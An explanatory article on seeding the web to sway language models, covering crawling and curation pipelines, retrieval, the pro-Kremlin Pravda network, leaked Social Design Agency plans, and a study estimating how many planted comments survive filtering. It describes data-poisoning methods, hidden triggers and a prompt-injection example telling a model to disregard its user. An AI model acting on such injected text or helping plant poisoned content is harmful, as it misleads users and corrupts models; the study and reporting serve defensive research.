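# Deliberate seeding of the web to influence what language models learn and say

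## How web text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on one. Most of what these models can output comes from an enormous quantity of text copied from the public web, and very little is written by their developers. An assistant with a search tool can also use web pages that it fetches while answering. Anyone with a website therefore has some chance of influencing what an assistant tells other people. Seeding means publishing text on the open web to change what language models learn or say. Propagandists do it to spread claims, and marketers do it to get brands recommended.

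A planted page reaches a language model in the same ways as any other page. Suppose a beekeeper publishes a page for other beekeepers on getting a hive through the winter. Her page can still influence an assistant's answer, either because a developer trained a model on it or because a search tool found it when somebody asked a question.

### Training

A crawler has to find the page first. Crawlers are programs that follow links around the web and save copies of what they find. AI companies run their own, but outsiders can study Common Crawl, a public archive that a nonprofit of the same name has built since 2007 and adds to every month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a typical month. The crawler ran from 7 to 20 August, and by 24 August anyone could download 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses the crawler had never visited before.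 This step is quick if the crawler picks the beekeeper's page. But Common Crawl decides where to send its crawler partly by how well other sites link to a domain, so a site that nobody links to may wait a long time.

Raw crawl data makes poor training material because it is full of navigation menus, spam and duplicates. Curation turns a crawl into a training corpus, the body of text on which a model first trains, by extracting text, filtering it and removing duplicates. Many companies keep their curation methods private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one of its models, gives how much data is left after each stage.

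The institute's researchers began with 104 Common Crawl instalments through the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. They used software to extract the readable text from each page's code. They then applied simple rules to remove pages from blocklisted addresses, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, common spam phrases, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, reduced it to 9.8 billion. Cutting long passages that recurred across the pool left 9.7 billion.

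Next, a small program called a classifier scored each remaining document for quality. The researchers had trained it to favour text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions, so a beekeeper who explains things clearly has an advantage. They sorted the documents by topic and score, trained many tiny models on different blends, and chose the blend they predicted would do best on a set of test tasks. The final corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text), 76% of them from Common Crawl web pages. It drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, or one for every eighty at the start. Any single page had a better chance of inclusion than that ratio suggests, because the starting count includes repeated crawls of the same page.

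Other developers filter pages differently. *Olmo 3* kept only English text. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus for other languages, reports that only about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed the English test its makers took from an earlier corpus. If the beekeeper had written in Polish, an English-only developer would have dropped her page regardless of its quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports scoring each document on factual accuracy, among other qualities, which in principle could catch a false page that reads well. A page in the archive is therefore not necessarily in a given model's training data, as the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) cautions in its own audit of the archive, *Pravda in the pipeline*.

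Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and predicts the next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more probable. This happens trillions of times. The beekeeper's page, like every other page about bees, shifts the weights slightly, but the model does not store a copy of it as a file. Some texts affect the weights enough that the model can reproduce them. When DFRLab gave a Meta model the opening sentence of certain archived articles, it produced the rest almost word for word.

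Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training, which means training it further on example conversations and on pairs of answers in which one is better, and rewarding good results. Post-training takes far less computing than building the base model, which took over 90% of the total for *Olmo 3*, but it can change much of what the model learned in pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted brand preferences in the pretraining text of small models and found that ordinary instruction tuning (post-training on example requests and replies) removed much of the preference, and more of it in the larger models. The result is a reason not to assume that whatever enters the corpus will appear in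 a model's answers. It does not establish that post-training protects the assistants people use, because the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

### Retrieval

The other route is retrieval, which fetches web pages when a user asks a question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If someone asks an assistant why a hive might starve in February, the software around the model sends a query to a search index, receives a list of pages, and adds text from some of them to the model's input alongside the question. The model uses both to write its answer. The beekeeper's page affects only that answer, and has to be retrieved again to affect the next user's.

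OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for material that may go into training, and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. A site owner can allow either and block the other in robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers may visit. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third program, ChatGPT-User, can open a page in response to a user's question. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a user initiates them.

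Training may also affect what retrieval finds. Common Crawl argues that a model will not add a brand to its search queries if the brand was absent from its training data, so the brand's pages will rarely come up. This is plausible, but Common Crawl wants websites to allow its crawler, so the claim needs independent evidence.

### How the routes differ

Because training is slow, a model's report can appear months after its last web crawl. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* used crawls up to October 2025 and was published in April 2026, about six months later. For *Olmo 3* the gap was about a year. A page posted after the cutoff can't be included until the next model, but a page that is included may have an effect for as long as people use the model.

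Retrieval can bring new web text into a chatbot's answers in less than a day. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, described his own test of this in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot dog eating, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up and putting himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were both repeating the ranking. He had made the test easier by picking a subject nobody else had written about. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to displace him with an invented contest of her own, but failed. Germain guesses that this was because several pages, including his own BBC article exposing the trick, had by then repeated his version. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest how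 fast retrieval can be and that the first page on a subject has an advantage.

A user's chance of noticing a planted claim also depends on how the claim reached the answer. When it comes from the model's weights, the answer doesn't show its source, and even researchers with full access to an open model cannot use its output to reconstruct an exact list of its training pages. With retrieval, the assistant can link to a source, but Germain complains that assistants only sometimes do, that people seldom click, and that the linked page does not always contain the claim. This is a reporter's summary of what he learned, not a measurement, though it fits how people use these tools. An ordinary search engine sends readers to the page itself, where they can see that the author of the ranking put himself first.

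When an assistant retrieves a bad page, the company that runs the assistant can block the site to keep the page out of later answers. Site owners can also remove their own sites from ChatGPT's search, which OpenAI says takes about 24 hours.

Removing a page from training data is harder, partly because the archive is difficult to edit. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing as Common Crawl's executive director, explains that the foundation cannot edit its published files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public indexes. PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* describes an investigation by The Atlantic, which found many New York Times articles still in the archive after a July 2023 removal request. Bloomberg's *News Organizations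 Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports a letter from a trade group demanding removal on behalf of news publishers, including CNN and NBC. These requests come from publishers who own the text, but nobody will request the removal of a planted page because its owner wants it to stay, so the developer has to catch it during curation.

After training it is too late for that. DFRLab says the only remedy for harmful content in a model's weights is a full and very expensive retraining, while Graf and colleagues say mitigation may require it. The more cautious claim is better, because later training weakened a planted preference in their own experiment. But weakening a preference does not necessarily delete its cause, and a developer who has not noticed a planted claim has no reason to try to remove it.

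### What counts as seeding

A web page counts as seeding if its publisher intends it to influence what language models learn or say, whether the text is true or false, political or commercial, on one site or ten thousand. Several narrower terms are in use. "LLM grooming" is the American Sunlight Project's term for mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate chatbot output. The usual example is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. Security researchers use "data poisoning" to mean placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour, either through the open web or by tampering with a dataset directly. Marketers use "generative engine optimization" (GEO) to mean writing or altering web content so that AI search tools cite, mention or recommend it.

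Seeding differs from using AI to write propaganda for people. If an agency uses a chatbot to write thousands of posts for voters, the posts can serve their purpose even if no other model ever processes them. Seeded text is aimed at a model, either as the final target or as a way to reach people, and a person may well have written all of it. One operation can do both.

Seeding also differs from prompt injection, in which a page contains a command to any model that processes it, perhaps hidden in white letters on a white background, to disregard the user and praise a product. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files in its archive called llms.txt, in which site owners offer language models a guide to their site, and found prompt injections in a few. A seeded page makes its claims openly, and its author relies on the model to treat them as information. Seeding is harder to counter in one respect,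 because a developer can train a model to disregard commands in web pages, but a search assistant that disregarded the claims in them would be useless.

Seeding most closely resembles search-engine spam, which also works through a machine. Spammers have long stuffed pages with keywords and bought links to push them up the rankings. But spammers need people to visit their pages, while seeding can succeed without a single human visitor. Graf and colleagues draw the same contrast between propaganda campaigns on social media and the attack they study, whose "readers" are crawlers and, eventually, language models. In practice the distinction is less clear, because search tools are also likely to fetch pages that rank well for people.

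### The authorless view

A common and reasonable view of the training corpus, which can be called the authorless view, does not account for deliberate seeding. It holds that nobody wrote a scraped corpus, or chose its contents, to determine how a model behaves. On this view, millions of people wrote the pages for their own purposes, developers filtered them by general rules, and any leanings the model acquires are unintended.

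The view is natural because it is true of the beekeeper and of most people who have put up a web page. They wrote for human readers, many of them before such language models existed and most of the rest without thinking about models. Common Crawl did not set out to shape models either. Skrenta says its purpose since 2007 has been to provide a free, open archive of the web for researchers, educators, journalists and developers.

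In June 2026, though, Common Crawl released a free guide for marketers. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) explains how to "stay visible in the crawl that trains" AI systems. Some of the people whose pages fill the archive now know what developers use it for, and write accordingly. Whether this weakens the authorless view depends on whether their pages get through crawling and curation or into search results, and whether they then change what a model says. If they do both, a further question is who, if anyone, is writing the corpus.

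## The pro-Kremlin campaigns and the evidence of their intent

Whether a page counts as seeding depends on its publisher's intent, which is usually harder to establish than the page's content. The Pravda network has published millions of pages of copied pro-Kremlin news, but the claim that it publishes them for language models is an inference from how the sites look and behave. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, do contain plans to influence AI systems, but reporters have found only a little of what it planned to build.

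### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network on 12 February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. Its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest 147, created from 2013 onwards, carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport and festivals. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers there. In June 2023 they launched five portals for Western countries that supported Ukraine, under the name Pravda, Russian for "truth". The portals are not connected to the Russian news outlets of the same name.

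None of these sites does any reporting. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, articles from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from local authorities, then translates them for the foreign portals. The translations VIGINUM examined were often bad, and one French article called Catherine Colonna, a former foreign minister, "The Column". Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five portals published 152,464 articles, or about 1,700 a day.

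Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer born in Crimea in 1988, founded the network. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a Czech news article, takes his biography from the EK Stratcom Centre, a group of Russian exiles who advise Western governments. By the group's account, he began working around 2010 in web development and search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting pages to rank highly in search results. He worked briefly for a state IT company that served the Russian occupation authorities in Crimea, and registered his own company, TigerWeb, in 2019. The EU sanctioned him in July 2025. The biography lists a payment from the Crimean company in 2018 and a larger one from the Russian search company Yandex in 2019. Both came before the invasion, so they do not establish who has paid for the Pravda portals.

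The network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), by a European group of fact-checkers, reported a significant expansion within weeks. Later counts are hard to compare because researchers counted different things. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington nonprofit, listed 182 domains and subdomains in February 2025, up from 59 the previous June. Many redirected to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. Some focused on a language, an organisation such as NATO or a head of state instead of a country. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from the same month, puts the wider collection at several hundred portals. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 sites in March 2025,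 according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher* (2025) adds that NewsGuard found the network covered 49 countries and dozens of languages.

Both of these summaries repeat the best-known statistic about the network, that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number is an estimate of a yearly rate, based on data from early 2025. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in a 48-hour window in late January or early February. The total was 2,134, an average of 213.4 per site. The project scaled this up to 20,273 articles every two days for the whole network, or more than 3.6 million a year. The two-day figure for 97 sites should be nearly 20,700, but the difference is small.

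The sample is so small that the estimate could easily be far off. One site, in Serbian, published 1,112 of the articles, more than the other nine combined, while the site for Guinea-Bissau published three. The researchers think their total is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including an American one that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. In its press announcement, the American Sunlight Project gave a rounder figure of at least 3 million a year. Pulse-Z, citing the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, gives a rate of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. If so, the total for 2024 was closer to 2.2 million, and the network was growing fast. All these figures count pages, and there are far fewer distinct texts. The sites for North Korea and Syria, for example, had identical English articles on their front pages.

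Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, studied the German site in 2026. According to Centrum.cz, she found that the site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Some of these channels belonged to Russian state media such as RT, and others had names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". Many articles flattered Russia or described Germany as a country in terminal decline, and some contained invented facts or deepfake photographs. Bews concluded that the site was meant primarily for chatbots. But it averaged 100 articles a day in June 2026, compared with roughly 730 a day over the three years. If both figures are right, the operators had cut output by more than four-fifths, which is a little odd if they were trying to flood models with German text.

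### Who the pages are for

The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" in a February 2025 report whose primary author, according to EU DisinfoLab, was Sophia Freuden. The Project argued that the Pravda network was so large, and so unpleasant for a person to use, that its most likely intended audience was automated. Many web designers try to make their pages visible to AI tools, but the Project distinguishes grooming by its "malign intent" to make models repeat a narrative. Pravda links in a chatbot's answers are therefore evidence of grooming in this sense only if the network's operators intended them to appear there.

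The Project wrote that the network "may" have been custom-built to influence language models, and offered two other motives that could coexist with that one. One was to saturate the web, so that people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia would keep coming across the material. The other was to make a claim seem to come from several independent places, because people tend to believe what they have encountered repeatedly. DFRLab went further in 2026, calling the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of certain models.

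The sites' tiny readership is the most striking evidence for this view. According to VIGINUM, the five portals averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, from 10,700 for the French one to 55,000 for the Spanish one. That is about three visits per new article, at the rate they had published that summer. Their posts on Telegram and the Russian social network VK got almost no response. More recently, The Decoder reported fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites. But a campaign that wanted human readers and failed to get them would have the same traffic, and its operators would have little reason to stop because automated copying is so cheap.

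The American Sunlight Project also lists faults that annoy human visitors: no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. VIGINUM noticed similar carelessness, including videos with Cyrillic titles on pages for French and German users, and inferred that the administrator probably spoke Russian and had automated the work badly. That explanation is simpler than deliberate design for crawlers. A site's owner might leave out a search box because crawlers don't need one, but broken scrolling doesn't help a crawler.

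The network's sitemap is stronger evidence of intent. A sitemap is a file listing a site's pages so that crawlers can find them without following every link. DFRLab partly attributes the presence of Pravda pages in Common Crawl to how the network set up its sitemap and robots.txt file. This suggests that somebody wanted crawlers to collect the pages, but the intended crawlers could have been Google's, since sitemaps are a standard tool of SEO, Shevchenko's former line of work.

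There is also direct evidence that the network could rank well in search results. VIGINUM found that the French portal did much better on narrow queries about current events than on broad ones. On 20 October 2023, for instance, it came first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate", but it did not appear among the top results for broad queries such as "France Ukraine". The American Sunlight Project treats this optimisation as evidence for grooming, since it shows the operators trying to get automated systems to pick up their content. But most people who optimise for search engines do so to reach human readers.

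The Project's argument from timing is weaker. It dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The operators registered the first Pravda domain that month, but the 41 sites for Ukraine had gone up between April and December 2022 with almost the same template and the same system of copying, so the method was in use before there was a popular chatbot to influence. The operators could still have repurposed it later, and some of the sites they added afterwards make little sense for human readers. The Basque site, for example, published nothing specific to Basque communities when the Project examined it. It would give Basque readers little reason to visit, but a developer short of Basque text might well collect its articles.

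DFRLab had given a different motive in 2025, when it described the portals as an effort to reach a wider audience and get round sanctions. Neither aim depends on language models. If sanctions block a Russian outlet's website, the same articles may still be available on a new domain. DFRLab's later claim about AI does not contradict the earlier one, because a page can serve both purposes without extra work.

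The closest thing to a declaration of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. *Russland infiltriert ChatGPT und Co* (2025), from the German technology site Basic Thinking, describes chatbots' repetition of Pravda stories as an apparent success for a strategy Dougan announced at the start of that year. His announcement is better evidence of the network's goal than a sitemap is, provided he has some say over the sites, which is uncertain. The EK Stratcom Centre thinks he probably had a part in the network's influence on AI, but names Shevchenko as the network's founder and operator.

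Sceptics often argue from the campaign's results. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) found "meagre support for the grooming theory", citing an audit in which 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. That is a reason to doubt that the campaign works, but it is much weaker evidence about what the operators want, because people often fail to do what they intend.

The public evidence about Pravda fits several motives. The two most plausible, search ranking and influencing AI, are nearly impossible to tell apart by examining the sites. Because AI assistants also rely on search indexes, an operator who wanted only to rank well on Google would build much the same website as one who wanted to influence ChatGPT's answers. Given how much publicity the idea has had, it is reasonable to think that the operators now want models to absorb their content. Establishing whether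 models were the main target from the beginning would require evidence of the operators' decisions, such as internal documents.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

Such documents exist for the Social Design Agency (SDA), which the United States, Britain and the EU have all sanctioned. It became known in the West for Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitated the websites of real news organisations. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats. The operators' programme, which they called "Project 2026", included Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks.

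The files are probably genuine. Most carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that the content and style matched SDA papers made public in 2024. The reporters also checked 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's content management system. Historical internet records confirmed that all 42 had existed, almost all at one Russian address that also appears in the files. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studied the earlier leak, had little doubt that the new one was genuine, according to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, which carries an investigation by the German news site T-Online. Germany's domestic intelligence service told T-Online that it could not yet comment on the files' authenticity.

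The German project is the clearest evidence of intent to influence AI. In a planning document dated 15 January 2026, the SDA described a German-language clone of Wikipedia. The SDA claimed that it had started the servers for this "self-updating knowledge base" and that the clone already had more than 200,000 pages. According to T-Online's analysis, the SDA wanted models such as ChatGPT to draw on its disinformation when answering questions in German.

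Neither news organisation identified the German site, and Bloomberg notes that the document does not name it, so the figure of 200,000 pages is the contractor's own claim. Even if true, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone can copy Wikipedia in bulk with software, and the count does not show how many pages contain altered text.

The monthly quotas are uncertain too, because the published accounts differ. Watson gives 500 manually edited articles a month for AI platforms and another 200 optimised for search engines. Baker and Bengani give 100 edited articles a month for search engines and a goal to "train" six AI platforms a month. The reporters may have used different passages or versions. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), a short radio item on T-Online's findings, misreported the 500 edited articles as 500 additional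 pages. Both detailed accounts support the conclusion that the SDA set itself monthly targets, some of which concerned AI.

It is also unclear what the SDA meant by "train", since an outsider cannot train ChatGPT. Staff might have planned to get the articles crawled, get them into search results, or paste them into chatbots. These targets measure the agency's own activity, so its staff could edit every article on schedule without changing any chatbot's answers.

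The plan for Armenia contains less about AI, but there is more evidence of actual websites. A proposal dated 14 April 2026, less than two months before a national election, described another Wikipedia clone. The site would include fabricated claims of crimes by a leading politician, and its editors would track which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own narratives there. The SDA expected 5,000 daily visitors within three months, so the site was meant at least partly for human readers.

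Baker and Bengani found three sites that match the proposal fairly well. They contained Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia, and one had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union from its article on the Armenian diaspora. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to conceal the Russian connection, and that site's hosting company had an office there. Websites run by a group that an SDA brochure names as a partner credited images to the same site. But all three sites were registered in January, well before the date on the proposal, so the circumstantial evidence linking them to the SDA is strong but not conclusive. Their internet provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the election.

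The SDA set up a website for a purported think tank, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", which rewrites articles from established journals to suit the Kremlin. One piece summarised a paper presented at a French institute but added its own conclusion, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. A German version was still only planned when T-Online reported on it. The planning papers describe the audience as European experts, so here too the SDA had human readers in mind.

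Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that the clones could last. He told Bloomberg that copying Wikipedia once is easy, but keeping a copy up to date takes a large community of editors. Outdated pages are a serious problem for a site that needs loyal readers, but they matter less for training, because a crawler can save them as easily as current ones. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, sees the greater danger in smaller languages, where AI companies may not have enough specialists to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

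### From one operation to the other

Some commentators treat the leak as proof of intent for Russia as a whole. The newsletter writer Olga Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, discusses the SDA and the Pravda network together and writes that Russia's intent "is not in dispute". She is right about the SDA's German project. The files also connect the agency's work to the Kremlin. Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official, discussed funding and approvals in the chats. In July 2024 she wrote that she was waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the deputy chief of staff.

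But Shevchenko's company and the SDA are different organisations, and neither Bloomberg nor T-Online reports any link between the leaked projects and the Pravda sites. The German plan also dates from January 2026, almost a year after the American Sunlight Project published its theory and newspapers around the world repeated it. The SDA may have picked up the idea from that coverage or had it independently. Its plan makes it more believable that Pravda's operators want to influence chatbots now, but it is poor evidence of what they wanted in 2023.

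The files also support the explanation that operations like Pravda exist partly to produce numbers for whoever pays for them. The SDA uses performance targets and case studies. In one case study, it credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying his mother flats in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of them from 19 "project contractors" who had shared it. If Shevchenko is paid by someone who judges him in a similar way, even a Guinea-Bissau site with three new articles in two days is useful, because it adds a country to the list he can report. No contract or payment record in these accounts shows such an arrangement, so this is an argument by analogy.

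Contractors may also count Western attention as a result. In one SDA chat, a participant noted that a false story had forced Armenia's prime minister to deny it. In another, a participant shared an article about a sabotage campaign in Germany and commented that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle "is writing about us". A contractor who thinks this way could show officials in Moscow alarmed reports about Russian control of chatbots as proof of success, even if the chatbots had barely changed. This would help explain why Pravda kept growing after VIGINUM exposed it, but so would indifference to exposure. The leaked chats also come from the SDA's staff, not Shevchenko's.

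## Which planted pages survive crawling and filtering

The SDA's quotas and the Pravda network's article counts don't show how much planted text reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted passage would get through crawling and curation, using public comments as their test case. DFRLab researchers instead searched Common Crawl for pages from known propaganda operations, then tested whether a model could reproduce them.

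### Comments on other people's pages

A propagandist doesn't need a website to seed the web. Many sites let visitors post comments, and a comment becomes part of the page's text. Graf and colleagues imagined an attacker who can do only what any visitor can do, does not know which pages a crawler will pick, and has no access to the developer's data or software. Such an attacker can only play the odds, which the researchers calculate as follows:

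P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the probability that a crawled page has somewhere to put the passage. P(captured) is the probability that a passage on such a page appears in the plain text that the developer's software extracts. P(not filtered) is the probability that the extracted page passes the filters.

To estimate P(injectable), the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate P(captured), they replaced the comments on such pages with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran the text extractor that Olmo 3's developers used. The extractor, which is meant to discard menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the passages.

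P(not filtered) combines three of Olmo 3's filters, applied in sequence. Simple rules on addresses, length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages with comments. The language filter, which keeps a page if a classifier rates it more than 65% likely to be English and it contains at least two very common English words, passed 40.4% of the remaining pages. Of the pages still left, 47.1% met the quality classifier's threshold for their topic. Together the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages with comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

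| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Passage survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The figures for the stages multiply to about 0.13% (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055), not the 0.15% given in the paper's introduction.

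These filters accept or reject whole pages, so if somebody posts a false claim about hive parasites under the beekeeper's article, her clear explanations help the comment get through. None of the filters checks whether a statement is true. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

Pages with planted text passed at a rate of 5.5%, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues concluded that the planted text had no significant effect on whether a page got through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which tests the output of poisoning tools already in use, gives a good reason to use raw web pages for this kind of comparison. Text from a finished corpus has already passed similar filters, so it is unusually likely to pass again.

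Because Olmo 3's filters are public, an attacker could also check a comment against them before posting it. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having a language model revise comments over several rounds, using the results of earlier ones. The revisions did not significantly improve survival, which would make sense if the filters' scores depend mostly on the rest of the page, which the attacker did not write.

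At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 planted documents into the final corpus. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because Souly and colleagues had found in 2025 that this many documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model. The 190,000 figure overstates the number of comments the attacker would have to post, because it includes every crawled page the attacker tries, and 96.6% of those pages have no comment section, leaving only about 6,400 that do.

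Other simplifications make the attack look easier than it would be. The researchers counted any page with comments as injectable, but many sites require an account to post. In their breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) accepted posts without one. An attacker limited to those pages would need about 820,000 attempts instead of 190,000. This estimate is rough because the breakdown lists more comment pages than the main sample had pages in total, so it must come from a different count.

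The researchers also never posted anything on a live site, since that could have harmed its users. They tested posting on their own local copies of a common blogging platform and simulated everything else. Their test passages replaced comments that site owners had already allowed to stay up, so the calculation leaves out spam filters and moderators. The sample came from pages Common Crawl had already saved, so the calculation also leaves out whether the crawler would return to save a new comment before it was removed.

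Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's source data. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, or about 73 million of the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. The estimate for 250 documents is more relevant to a real campaign.

The filters also come from one open pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. If a developer kept text in every language and changed nothing else, the inclusion rate would rise to about 0.33%. The 0.13% figure is a rough estimate for one kind of text in one pipeline. At that rate, any single page is unlikely to be included, but someone who can post in bulk could feasibly get some pages in.

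Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, a step this estimate omits. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase the pages. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents. Trigger phrases attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content itself survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore works well against sabotage that depends on exact strings, including most hidden triggers, but poorly against ordinary persuasion, which is what propagandists and marketers usually want to plant.

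Common Crawl misses most web advertisements because they load only when a browser runs a script on the page. It saves pages without running scripts, which leaves an empty slot where the ad would be. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in the archive and found no text ads. Ads might otherwise be an even easier route than comments, because ad networks place them on huge numbers of sites without asking each owner to approve them.

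They then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. About three-quarters of the slots filled with a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. A few contained readable text, all of it either Google's topic suggestions or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which site owners publish as ordinary text and crawlers can save like any other page.

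### Propaganda sites in the archive

People who run their own sites can publish whatever they like without a moderator removing it, but a crawler has to select the site, and a developer can block the site's address. DFRLab's April 2026 audit shows how much the results vary between operations.

Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. DFRLab suggests that the crawler had begun to rank the domain higher. The crawler gives a domain higher priority when other sites link to it, and other sites had been linking to the Pravda portals. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to them on Wikipedia, across 44 languages, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found hundreds of other web pages citing the network. These links may well have helped, but DFRLab's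 figures don't establish that they caused the increase.

The increase is steep partly because it started from almost nothing. The site was growing faster than the archived part of it, and 40,000 pages is one for every 54,000 pages in a single month's crawl. DFRLab calls the number "paltry" beside the whole archive, yet predicts that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. That prediction goes further than the evidence, because the effect depends on how many of the pages pass the filters, which the audit did not measure, and on how much other text covers the same subjects. There may be no other text about a made-up event in a small town, for example, but there are thousands of articles about a major battle.

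To test whether a model had absorbed archived text, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentences of articles to continue. The researchers needed a base model because post-training makes this kind of recall harder to detect in an assistant, and few large base models are public. But Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer, so DFRLab could not meaningfully test whether the model had absorbed them. The audit shows only that Pravda pages are in the archive.

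DFRLab bases its claim that training data "has already been compromised" on other material, chiefly a January 2023 RT article that repeated a false Kremlin story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost verbatim when given its opening. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab thinks this repetition is the likely reason the model could reproduce it.

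How many of the 17 saved copies end up in training data depends on how the developer removes duplicates. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used set of public corpora. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so an article saved in several crawls could appear several times. Li and colleagues calculate that removing duplicates across the whole corpus would have left 58 million. Meta uses its own methods, and its copies of the RT article may have come from other websites. The test is still good evidence that Llama trained on the text, but it does not show that an assistant built on Llama would endorse the story, because a base model will continue a false article as readily as a true one.

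The test gave the opposite result for Doppelgänger, the SDA campaign. The model could not reproduce pages from one of its sites, "Reliable Russian News", although Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 of them in 2023. This is weak evidence that archived pages may never reach a model, because models also fail to reproduce most of the text they train on, though DFRLab takes it as confirmation.

That gap can be large. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) at the Latvian company Tilde gave their model the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data. Only 51 of its continuations overlapped substantially with the real second half, and most of those were code or translated sentence pairs. Llama is much larger, so its rate may differ, but it could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages without being able to recite one.

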